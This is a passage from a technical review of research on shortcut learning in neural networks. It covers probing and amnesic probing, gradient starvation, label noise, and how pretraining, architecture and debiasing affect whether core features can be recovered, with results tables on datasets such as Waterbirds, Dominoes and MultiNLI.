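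Measuring how much effort a probe needs to read out a feature suits the view that harder features are present but faint, because the result is graded rather than yes-or-no. Hermann and Lampinen report probe accuracies, as do Kirichenko and colleagues, but accuracy doesn't show how much effort the readout took.

### Why decodability does not prove use

Ravichander and colleagues tested the link between decodability and use by making a feature useless for the training task. They selected MultiNLI sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help classify them. They compared networks trained on these 69,652 pairs with networks trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

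Probes decoded tense about equally well from both groups of networks, with 78.4% to 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 80.4% to 82.9% after ordinary training. The automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense training data. Pretrained embeddings explain much of the decodability, but Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encoded properties they didn't need even without those embeddings. In synthetic tasks, probes also decoded a property well above chance when it was random noise with respect to the label.

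An experimenter can test whether a network uses a feature by removing it and seeing how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT's word predictions in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the representation, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common value. Removing any directions can make predictions worse, so for comparison they ran a separate test in which they removed the same number of random directions instead. The table gives results for sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy on these was about 94% before any removal.

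| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Word prediction without the property | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

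Parts of speech and phrase boundaries were both easy to decode. Removing information about parts of speech made word prediction much worse, but removing phrase boundaries did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Whether a decodable property matters can also depend on the condition. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

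Removal may also delete other features that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the true value of the removed property and retrained the layers above. This restored most of the lost accuracy for parts of speech but not for grammatical dependency labels, where accuracy rose only to 73.8%. They had removed 738 directions for those labels, and removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 12.3%. On Waterbirds, experimenters would again need balanced images, so that removing the bird feature would not also remove the background feature.

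A feature can influence a network's output even if deleting it leaves the predicted label unchanged. In the earlier two-entry example with weights (2, 0.3), deleting the hard entry changes every score by 0.3 but no predicted label. Elazar and colleagues therefore also measured how much the full set of output probabilities changed.

### Conflicting cues, blanked cues and decoding

The experiments on shortcut learning mostly use three tests: presenting images in which the two cues conflict, blanking out the easy cue, and fitting a new probe to the representation. The table applies them to four versions of the two-entry example. Blanking sets the easy entry to 0, and the experimenter fits the probe on balanced data. The noise in the third row has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a score of exactly 0 counts as a guess.

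| Hard entry | Output weights | Conflicting cues | Easy cue blanked | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | (2, 0.3) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ±1 | (2, 0) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| ±0.1 with noise | (2, 0.3) | 0% | 69% | 69% |
| Always 0 | (2, 0.3) | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Tests with conflicting cues, where the easy cue is always wrong, give 0% accuracy in every row. They show which feature the network relies on, but not whether the other feature is underweighted, weakly represented or missing. Making the easy cue random has the same limitation, because accuracy is then 50% in every row. On real images, unfamiliar backgrounds can also cause errors, as they did for the network trained on birds against grey.

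Blanking can reveal a small output weight on the hard feature, as in the first row, but it depends on what the network makes of the blank. If a blank background produced an easy value of −0.2 instead of 0, a waterbird would score

2 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.1,

and the network would mislabel every waterbird although its weights had not changed. The blacked-out half of a Dominoes image, which a network may treat as a one, poses this problem. The error can also go the other way, since a bird against plain grey is easier to recognize than one in a forest.

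Decoding does not need blank inputs, because the probe reads representations of complete images that contain both cues. It is also the only one of the three tests that distinguishes the second row, where a new output layer would solve the problem, from the fourth, where it could not. But it gives the same result for the first two rows, although only the network in the first row gives the hard feature any weight. Its result also depends on the probe and the baseline, as with the coats and dresses in Dominoes.

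## When training learns the harder feature and when it does not

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, and the examples with the highest loss drive most of the change. Once the network uses an easy feature to classify an example confidently and correctly, the example's loss is close to zero and it hardly affects the weights. A harder feature that could also have classified the example then has little chance to develop. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. It analyses inputs where every example has one feature and only some have a second, and shows that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

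*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives an example with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network relies on the horizontal coordinate alone, even though its boundary then passes very close to the points. The network still did not learn the curved boundary with longer training, weight decay, dropout or a different optimizer.

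They also prove a theorem about two features in a network trained with weight decay. If *s*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *z*₂ is the trained network's response to the second, the first feature starves the second when

d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0,

so that strengthening the first feature weakens the response to the second. This happens whenever the first feature is the stronger one and the two overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that suits very wide networks. Training then changes how strongly the output responds to each feature, but not the features themselves. The theorem therefore describes neglect more directly than it describes a feature that never forms.

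### A simple case with logistic loss

A toy example illustrates how the pressure to learn a core feature depends on how well an easy feature predicts the label. The label *y* is +1 or −1, the core feature *c* always equals *y*, and the easy feature *e* equals *y* with probability *p*. The score is *a* · *e* + *w* · *c*, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−*y* · score)). Suppose the model has learned the easy feature but not the core one, so *w* = 0.

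1. With *w* = 0, the average loss is lowest at *a* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The model then gives a probability of *p* to the label that the easy feature indicates.
2. Each example pushes *w* upwards by 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
3. If the easy feature agrees with the label, this push is 1 − *p*. If it disagrees, the push is *p*.
4. The two kinds of example make up shares *p* and 1 − *p* of the data, so the average push is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

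| Predictivity of the easy feature | Push towards the core feature | Compared with no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

At *p* = 0.95, the 5% of examples that break the correlation supply half of the push, and each of them pushes 19 times as hard as an ordinary example. At *p* = 1, no finite weight is best, so the push only approaches 0 as *a* grows. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the same reduction in *Complexity Matters* for a network with one hidden layer. Once part of the network has learned the easy feature, the gradient towards the core feature in the rest of the network is 4*p*(1 − *p*) times what it would be without the correlation, which gives the last column of the table.

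The example leaves out memorization. If a large network memorizes the minority examples, their loss falls and their half of the push toward the harder feature disappears. They also stop limiting the weight on the easy feature, so that weight keeps growing and the push from the other examples fades too. The network ends up much as it would at *p* = 1, even though the training set contains exceptions.

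It also leaves out training time. A push of 0.0198 is small but positive, so a model can still learn the core feature if it trains for long enough on fresh examples, though it may not if training stops early.

Finally, the example omits the difficulty of building the core feature. The model receives *c* ready-made and only has to give it a weight, whereas a real extractor may have to build the feature first. For an XOR of two bits, increasing the weight on either bit alone does not improve the prediction, so training may at first make very little progress toward using the XOR, even when there is pressure to use it.

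### Noise in the core feature

The core feature may also fail to match some of the training labels. Pezeshki and colleagues used a version of Coloured MNIST in which the label is whether a digit is below five, with 25% of the labels wrong. Shape can therefore predict at most 75% of labels correctly. Colour matched the label for 90% of images in one half of the training data and 80% in the other half, but for only 10% in the test data.

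An ERM network reached 91.1% training accuracy but only 23.7% test accuracy, compared with 73.0% test accuracy for a network trained on grey images. Always following the colour would give about 85% training accuracy, and no rule based on colour and shape could do better, so the ERM network had probably memorized some of the exceptions. In this dataset colour is both easier than shape and more predictive, so we can't tell from this result which advantage mattered.

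Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, isolated the effect of noise in a model where neither feature is harder to compute. The core features *x*₁ determine the label up to some noise, and during training the spurious features *x*₂ are noisy copies of the label:

*y* = *x*₁β + ε_core,  *x*₂ = *y*γ + ε_spu.

In the test environment, *x*₂ is only the noise ε_spu. The vectors β and γ have length 1, and the two noises have standard deviations η_core and η_spu. A two-layer linear network trains on unlimited data to minimize squared error. The experimenter then refits the network's output layer in the test environment, as in last-layer retraining.

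The training error is lowest when the network bases a share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of its prediction on the core features and the rest on the spurious ones. With equal noise, each gets half. If the core noise has twice the standard deviation of the spurious noise, the core share is only 20%.

A representation with a single entry shows why this share still matters after retraining. The entry contains α times the core signal and 1 − α times the spurious one, and a new output layer can only rescale it. Dividing by α restores the core signal to full size. It also enlarges the spurious part, which is now pure noise, to a variance of

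((1 − α)/α)² η_spu² = η_core⁴ / η_spu².

No predictor can avoid the core noise, which has variance η_core². The total squared error is therefore 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error.

The first theorem of Ye and colleagues gives this same factor as an upper limit after long training, for wider representations and whenever η_core is smaller than η_spu. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, the error is at most 25% above the minimum. Their second theorem covers the opposite case. When η_core is larger than η_spu, the error is at least

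1 + *k* · η_core² / (2η_spu²)

times the minimum, where *k* is at most 1 and depends on the learned weights and the spread of the core features. With twice as much core noise and *k* = 1, the error is at least three times the minimum.

Ye and colleagues conclude that ERM recovers core features only when those features are much less noisy than the spurious ones. But the formulas don't contain a sharp threshold. The first limit rises smoothly to twice the minimum as the two noise levels become equal, and the second gives little information when *k* is small.

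### Training that makes a representation worse

To test this, Ye and colleagues made noisy versions of Dominoes from cars and trucks paired with zeros and ones. They swapped the labels of 0% to 20% of the vehicles and, separately, 0% to 20% of the digits, then paired images whose labels matched after the swaps. This gave 25 combinations of noise levels, each with 10,000 training images. They trained a ResNet-18, starting from ImageNet weights, and then refitted its output layer on images with random digits. For comparison, they fitted an output layer to the same ResNet-18 before it had trained on Dominoes.

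When the vehicles had less noise than the digits, training improved the refitted classifier's accuracy by up to 6.7 points compared with using the ImageNet representation as it was. As the vehicle noise rose or the digit noise fell, the gain shrank and then became a loss of up to 12 points.

The results on photographs were less uniform. On Waterbirds, where the background has 5% noise, training raised worst-group accuracy after refitting by 1.8 points when the bird labels were clean. With 6% of the bird labels wrong, training already did harm, and with 10% wrong it cost 5.5 points. On a version of CelebA with about 6% spurious noise, the gain fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 but stayed positive, even with 10% core noise. (The groups here divide the images by spurious feature only, because wrong labels would make the usual four groups meaningless.)

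Wrong labels can damage a representation even without a competing feature, so the Waterbirds and CelebA results, where only the core noise varied, are weaker evidence for competition than the Dominoes results. On Dominoes, making the digits more reliable reduced the benefit of training even when the vehicle noise stayed the same.

Gradient starvation can't explain the 12-point drop by itself, because a feature that receives no gradient should stay about as decodable as it was before training. Something else must make it less decodable, perhaps weight decay, which shrinks weights that the gradient does not maintain, or changes to weights that both features share. This decline may continue late in training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* used ten-class Dominoes at 100% correlation and found that a logistic regression on the last layer became less accurate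 on images with mismatched digits towards the end of training.

### Which feature the network learns first

Qiu and colleagues used strings of +1s and −1s to vary the difficulty of the core and spurious features. The core feature is a function of one set of bits and always matches the label. The spurious feature is a simpler function of other bits and matches the label with probability *p*. The remaining bits are noise.

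They used two kinds of function. A parity is the product of all its bits, so knowing some of them does not help to predict it. A staircase function is the sign of

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + …,

which a network can learn one term at a time. Adding bits makes either function harder, but the difficulty grows much faster for parities. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases are closer to real data, because learning the simpler terms helps with the later ones and the loss curves look more like those on real datasets.

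For parities, they calculated how strongly the first gradient step favours each set of bits over the noise bits. In simplified form, the advantage is (*p* − ½)*g*(*s*) for a spurious parity of *s* bits and ½*g*(*c*) for a core parity of *c* bits, where *g* falls steeply as the number of bits grows. The spurious bits therefore get the larger push if

(2*p* − 1) · *g*(*s*) > *g*(*c*).

For a 21-bit input, *g*(4) is about 20 times *g*(10), so a 4-bit spurious parity has the advantage over a 10-bit core parity once *p* exceeds about 0.52.

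Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, arrive at a condition of the same form from a different model. They treat a wide network as linear in its parameters, and call the strengths of the spurious and core features β_s and β_c. If

(2*p* − 1) · β_s > β_c,

there is a period at the start of training when the expected score has the right sign on every majority example and the wrong sign on every minority example. At *p* = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature for this to happen. At *p* = 0.6, it must be five times as strong.

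Their measurements on Waterbirds are consistent with this. They recorded a ResNet-50's scores for images of landbirds on land, for the cut-out birds alone, and for the backgrounds alone. The background scores settled much sooner than the bird scores.

Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" without a fixed definition, so the condition is hard to check before training. The condition also covers only an initial period, so it can predict which feature the network learns first but not whether it eventually learns the other.

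### Slower learning and limited data

To see whether networks learn the core feature after the spurious one, Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on a steady supply of new examples. They measured how long the networks took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy on balanced data. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused a clear delay.

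The strength of the correlation had little effect on training time up to about 0.8, above which training time rose sharply. Even at 0.99, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. The factor 4*p*(1 − *p*) falls smoothly, so it does not explain the sudden rise. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the spurious feature may need a minimum correlation before it gets the larger initial push, and that a network has more trouble unlearning it when the correlation is high. For the 4-bit and 10-bit parities above, that minimum would be far below 0.8, so the second explanation seems more likely there.

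With a fixed training set, networks can fail to learn the harder feature at all, rather than just learning it later. When the networks had only 20,000 examples of a parity task, many runs ended with a low correlation with the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the initial weights.

Qiu and colleagues also tested two tasks with limited data and a fairly hard spurious feature. One had a 14-bit core staircase and a 10-bit spurious staircase that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other was a version of Dominoes with cat or dog as the core feature and car or truck as the spurious feature, with a correlation of 95%. The table converts their correlations into accuracy on balanced data.

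| Task | Trained without the correlation | ERM | ERM with a new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircases | 88% | 78% | 81% |
| Cats and dogs with vehicles | 85% | 69% | 78% |

A new output layer recovered about 3 of the 10 lost points on the staircases and about half of the loss on the animals. The remaining loss suggests a weaker feature extractor, although the held-out data may also have been too limited to find the best weights. Kirichenko and colleagues had linked poor decoding to cases where the features were perfectly correlated and differed greatly in difficulty. Here the correlation was imperfect and the difference in difficulty was smaller, yet much of the loss remained. A small difference evidently does not guarantee a good representation when the core feature is hard and data are scarce.

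### Whether the two features occupy separate units

In the bit-string networks, Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights of individual hidden units. Some units soon had most of their weight on the spurious bits, and it stayed there. Other units, which had not responded to the spurious bits early on, later developed large weights on the core bits. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence of a similar division between units in the XOR task.

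This division may keep a small network from ever learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a unit that encodes the spurious feature receives no gradient on the core bits later in training. Only the remaining units can then learn the core feature, and a small network may have too few of them.

It also helps explain why retraining the output layer works. On the parity task, retraining that layer on balanced data cut the average output weight of the spurious units from 0.97 to 0.01. The average for the core units fell only from 1.53 to 0.57, so the spurious units lost nearly all their relative influence. Without retraining, the spurious units persisted when the correlation was high, even after the network had learned the core feature, but gradually faded when it was around 0.6.

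The evidence from image networks is weaker. For each dataset, Qiu and colleagues fitted one new output layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious feature. They then counted the units with large weights in each layer. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected if both sets were chosen at random from the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Units for the core feature | Units for the spurious feature | Units in both | Expected by chance |
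|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The small overlaps are not evidence that training keeps the features apart, although Qiu and colleagues take them as a sign of two separate subnetworks. Two small sets drawn at random from many units rarely share more than a few, and these overlaps are slightly larger than chance would produce. The overlaps do show that the two readouts can rely on mostly different units. When Qiu and colleagues removed the shared units on Waterbirds, accuracy on the bird fell only from about 92% to 89%.

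### How the designs differ

The experiments behind the suppression and retraining views differ in most of the conditions discussed here. The table compares the experiments that tested the representation and the two later studies that varied noise and complexity. A feature's error rate is how often it disagrees with the training label.

| Experiment | Error rate of the harder feature | Error rate of the easier feature | Training examples | Starting weights | Easier and harder feature | Harder feature after training |
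|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen, images | 0% | 0% | 4,900 | Random | Colour and shape | Less decodable than at the start in some layers |
| Hermann and Lampinen, bit strings | 10% | 0% to 50% | 256 | Random | Linear rule and XOR | Not reliably decodable once the easy feature dominates |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes with vehicles | 0% | 0%, 1% or 5% | At most 10,000 different vehicles | Random | Digit and vehicle | Close to the ceiling, except at 0% |
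| Kirichenko and colleagues, Waterbirds | 0% | 5% | 4,795 | ImageNet | Background and bird | Highly decodable |
| Ye and colleagues, Dominoes | 0% to 20% | 0% to 20% | 10,000 | ImageNet | Digit and vehicle | From 6.7 points better than at the start to 12 points worse |
| Qiu and colleagues, bit strings | 0% | 1% or more | Unlimited | Random | Shorter and longer parities or staircases | Learned eventually |

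Differences in how often the easier feature is wrong explain a good part of the disagreement. In Hermann and Lampinen's competition between colour and shape, both features were perfect predictors, so in the simple case a network that has learned one gains nothing in training from learning the other. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues got poor results when the digit perfectly predicted the vehicle, but their networks learned the vehicle well when the digit was wrong 1% or 5% of the time.

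Pretraining can't fully explain the better results, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained their Dominoes networks from random weights. It may still explain much of the success on Waterbirds.

The bit-string task is harder to reconcile with the others. At a predictivity of 0.8, the easy feature was wrong on 20% of examples and the XOR on 10%. Under Ye and colleagues' condition, the network should have favoured the XOR, but it already relied more on the easy feature. Their model leaves out difficulty, which probably explains the mismatch.

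Gradient starvation in its simple form doesn't explain the result either. If a core feature has predictivity *q* and its errors are independent of the easy feature's, the push towards it is

(2*q* − 1) · 2*p*(1 − *p*).

With *q* = 0.9, this is 0.4 when the easy feature is uninformative and 0.256 when *p* = 0.8, a drop of about a third, which would slow learning but hardly stop it.

The small training set could turn such a delay into a failure, although it was large enough for the network to learn the XOR when the easy feature was weak. At *p* = 0.8, the easy feature misclassifies about 51 of the 256 examples, few enough for the network to memorize. The XOR would still misclassify about 26, so learning it would only roughly halve the number to memorize. In the noise-free tasks of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, the core feature fits every example, and memorization is useless because the training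 examples are always new.

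## How pretraining, architecture and training method change what can be recovered

When a probe decodes the core feature from a network trained on shortcut data, the feature may have formed during that training or during pretraining. Most of the high recovery figures so far come from networks that started with ImageNet or language-model weights, so they don't show which. To investigate this, Izmailov and colleagues in 2022 varied the extractor's training method, architecture and starting weights, and measured worst-group accuracy after Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) each time. They also fitted a second readout in the same way to predict the spurious feature instead of the label.

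Their six datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and two whose images look little like ImageNet photographs, FMOW and CXR-14. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. Its groups are world regions, and only 2% of the training images show Africa. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the positive images also show a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, so a network can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

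### Robust training compared with ordinary training

The main rival to ERM in these experiments is *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks. Instead of the average loss, group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over *g* [average loss in group *g* + *C*/√*n*_*g*].

Here *n*_*g* is the number of training examples in the group, and the experimenter chooses *C*. The added term accounts for a model's tendency to do worse on new data than on training data when a group is small. With *C* = 1, the term is 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

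Group DRO can fail if the network memorizes its training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. This satisfies both group DRO's objective of low worst-group loss and ERM's objective of low average loss. With default regularization, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA from both methods. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM fell to 25.0%.

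Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether group DRO improves the representation or only the output layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. After DFR gave both networks new output layers, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. If group DRO had built a better representation of the birds, it should have kept an advantage, but its 22-point lead disappeared.

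The table gives the results for the other datasets. CXR-14 has no group labels for its training images, so the robust method there is a simpler one that samples both classes equally often. The CXR-14 figures are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50% is chance. They are for whichever comparison is harder, healthy patients against sick patients with a drain or healthy patients against sick patients without one.

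| Dataset | ERM | Robust training | ERM after DFR | Robust training after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| CXR-14 (AUC) | 68.8% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

On CelebA, the gap shrank from 46.6 points to 1.7. After DFR, no robust method beat ERM by more than about two points on any dataset. Robust training therefore seems to work mainly by giving better output weights to features that ERM also makes available. The group DRO runs that continued to the end of training support this. Their worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 66.3%, but a new output layer raised it to 90.4%, so hair colour was still decodable.

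DFR is too imprecise to settle differences of one or two points. On CivilComments, it lowered group DRO's accuracy from 80.4% to 77.3%, so the refitted layer was at least three points worse than the best available one. DFR may have underestimated the ERM representation too.

The FMOW and CXR-14 results also need separate interpretation. Refitting raised accuracy on FMOW by about ten points for both methods, but part of that gain is adaptation to newer images, because the held-out and test images come from the same later years and the training images are older. CXR-14 has no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so the experimenters couldn't balance the groups and instead fitted the new layer to all the held-out images.

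The networks in this comparison also started from the same pretrained model on each dataset. Their representations may have been equally good because ERM learns core features as well as group DRO does, or because neither method added much to what pretraining had already learned.

### Features present before training

To separate these explanations, Izmailov and colleagues fitted output layers to pretrained networks without first training those networks on the target data. On Waterbirds, the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the extractor on Waterbirds first raised this to between 91.1% and 92.9%, depending on the experiment. The ImageNet features therefore accounted for all but three to five points of the recovered accuracy.

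Training on Waterbirds made even less difference to ConvNeXt Large, a larger and newer convolutional network, which scored 94% before and 94.3% after. The network was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning.

In the earlier experiment, the extractor trained without minority groups still reached 89.9% with a new output layer, less than two points above the 88.2% for a network with no Waterbirds training. The experiment therefore shows that training on a perfect shortcut left the pretrained bird features largely intact, but it is weak evidence that such training can create them.

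On the other image datasets, training on the target data improved the core readout for every network tested. The gain on CelebA was still modest for the strongest networks. The best result was 88.3% without CelebA training and 92.2% with it. FMOW and CXR-14 are better tests of whether training builds features, because a network can't simply reuse what it learned about everyday objects. The consistent gains on these two datasets show that ERM improves core features despite a spurious correlation, although these networks also started from ImageNet weights.

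Even after DFR, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive with pretrained networks on Waterbirds or FMOW. It also did worse than them on CelebA, but by much less. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. CelebA has 162,770 training images for two classes, compared with 4,795 for two classes in Waterbirds and about 77,000 for 62 classes in FMOW. Poor results from random weights therefore don't show that the shortcut suppressed the core feature, because 4,795 images may be too few to learn to recognize the birds well even without a shortcut. Distinguishing these explanations would require training a second network from random weights on images in which the background does not predict the bird.

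Supervised pretraining on ImageNet labels gave the best representations overall. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and DINO, which don't use the labels, came close, so the benefit doesn't depend on learning named categories.

On MultiNLI, neither pretraining nor training on the task was enough on its own. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a linear readout from BERT-Base. Chance is 33% for the relation between the sentences and 50% for the presence of a negation word.

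| BERT-Base | Relation between sentences (core) | Negation word (spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no MultiNLI training | 37.4% | 69.9% |
| Random weights, then MultiNLI training | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| Pretrained, then MultiNLI training | 73.8% | 83.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the pretrained network's representation barely supported the core task, with a linear readout scoring only 37.4%. Fine-tuning therefore did much more than reweight features that a linear layer could already read. But the same training from random weights left the core readout only about 12 points above chance, though it made the negation word almost perfectly decodable. Pretraining evidently supplied knowledge of language that the network could turn into a usable core feature during fine-tuning. That score covers only a linear readout from one representation, so the pretrained network may have held the necessary information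 in other layers or in a nonlinear form.

This result differs sharply from the one on Waterbirds, where the core feature was usable before training. The term "pretrained features" covers both cases, but only on Waterbirds could an experimenter have skipped training the extractor and lost little.

### Architecture, regularization and optimizer

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on FMOW and CXR-14. On every dataset except CXR-14, networks with higher average accuracy on data like the training set also had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR, and the relation was close to linear. The relation was looser before DFR, when many of the Waterbirds networks had a worst-group accuracy of only about 20%, whatever their average accuracy.

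Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same pattern. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet set, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after DFR. A smaller ConvNeXt reached 50.6% on FMOW, compared with 41.6% for the ResNet-50. The ConvNeXt networks had both a newer architecture and more pretraining data than the ResNet-50, so we can't attribute the gains to either one alone. The default training settings also worked poorly for some of the transformers, so the comparison between the two families is less exact.

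The choice of language model mattered at least as much. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose from 73.8% with BERT-Base to 84.8% with DeBERTa-Large, a newer and larger model, while the decodability of the negation word fell from 83.6% to 68.3%. DeBERTa-Large also started out better, scoring 61.8% on the core task before any MultiNLI training. By comparison, group DRO improved BERT's representation by less than a point.

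Weight decay mostly affected the output layer. On CelebA, the network without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards. FMOW was the only image dataset where some weight decay seemed to help the representation. On MultiNLI, too much weight decay damaged the representation of the core feature first. Raising the setting from 0 to 3 lowered the core readout from 73.8% to 66.0% but raised the negation readout from 83.6% to 94.4%. At a setting of 10, both had fallen, to 39.9% and 66.0% respectively. We would expect this order if an easier feature survives with smaller weights, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

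Data augmentation could also make the core feature harder to recover. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but gave 30% on FMOW, compared with 42% without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that blending makes detailed satellite images too hard to learn from. Erasing random rectangles lowered the core readout on Waterbirds, perhaps because a rectangle can hide a whole bird but rarely the whole background.

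Five or fewer passes through the data were enough for a near-optimal readout on every dataset. Further ERM training neither helped nor hurt the readout, even where it lowered the network's own worst-group accuracy. The late decline in networks trained on ten-class Dominoes therefore does not seem to be general, at least for pretrained networks.

Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the optimizer affects where core-feature forgetting occurs. In their fine-tuned image networks, it accounted for 33.5% of the variance in how forgetting was distributed across layers, compared with 21.0% for the frequency of the shortcut and 9.1% for the architecture. The output layer's shares of 81% and 64% given earlier for DeiT-Ti on the watermarked photographs came from training with AdamW. With stochastic gradient descent they were 84.5% and 71.6%, so AdamW left more of the loss in the extractor. Which layers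 encoded spurious features depended mainly on the dataset and the architecture.

### What debiasing leaves in a language model

Making a network's answers less biased does not necessarily make the spurious feature harder to decode. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested this in BERT models that classify pairs of sentences. One of the spurious features was word overlap. The second sentence usually follows from the first if all its words appear there, but "the cat chased the dog" does not follow from "the dog chased the cat".

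The debiasing methods they tested train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then use its predictions to shift the main model's training toward other examples. One method multiplies the loss on each example by

(1 − *p*_b)^γ,

where *p*_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model classifies correctly with a probability of 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while one at 0.5 keeps 25%.

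Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect overlap, using equal numbers of overlapping and other pairs. They report accuracy and *compression*, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe, divided by the length of the online code described earlier. Higher compression means a feature is easier to extract. The table gives their results for MultiNLI. Its last column shows accuracy on overlapping pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

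| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Eight debiased versions | 3.6 to 4.9 | 90.9% to 93.6% | 53.2% to 75.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method made it easier still while improving the model's answers. Raising γ from 1 to 4 also made overlap steadily easier to extract. This may be because a model has to recognize overlapping pairs to treat them differently.

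Models with more extractable shortcuts don't always give better answers. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the correlation between extractability and performance ranged from −0.26 to 0.76 and was positive in six, but each correlation was based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, two debiased models handled misleading overlap better than the ordinary model, although overlap was slightly less extractable from them. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) confirmed that most debiasing methods increase extractability, but found that its own method, DCT, lowered it for several shortcuts.

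These probes concern the spurious feature, so they don't show whether fine-tuning removed anything useful. Mendelson and Belinkov also probed nine linguistic properties before and after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Average compression fell for all nine, although some of the drops were tiny or within the variation between runs. For detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, compression was 1.39 with random weights, 2.41 after pretraining and 1.61 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning removed nearly four fifths of the gain from pretraining. For tense, compression fell from 3.05 to 2.38, a loss of about two fifths of that gain. Debiased models differed little from the ordinary fine-tuned model on these properties.

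### Whether fine-tuning removes or bypasses pretrained features

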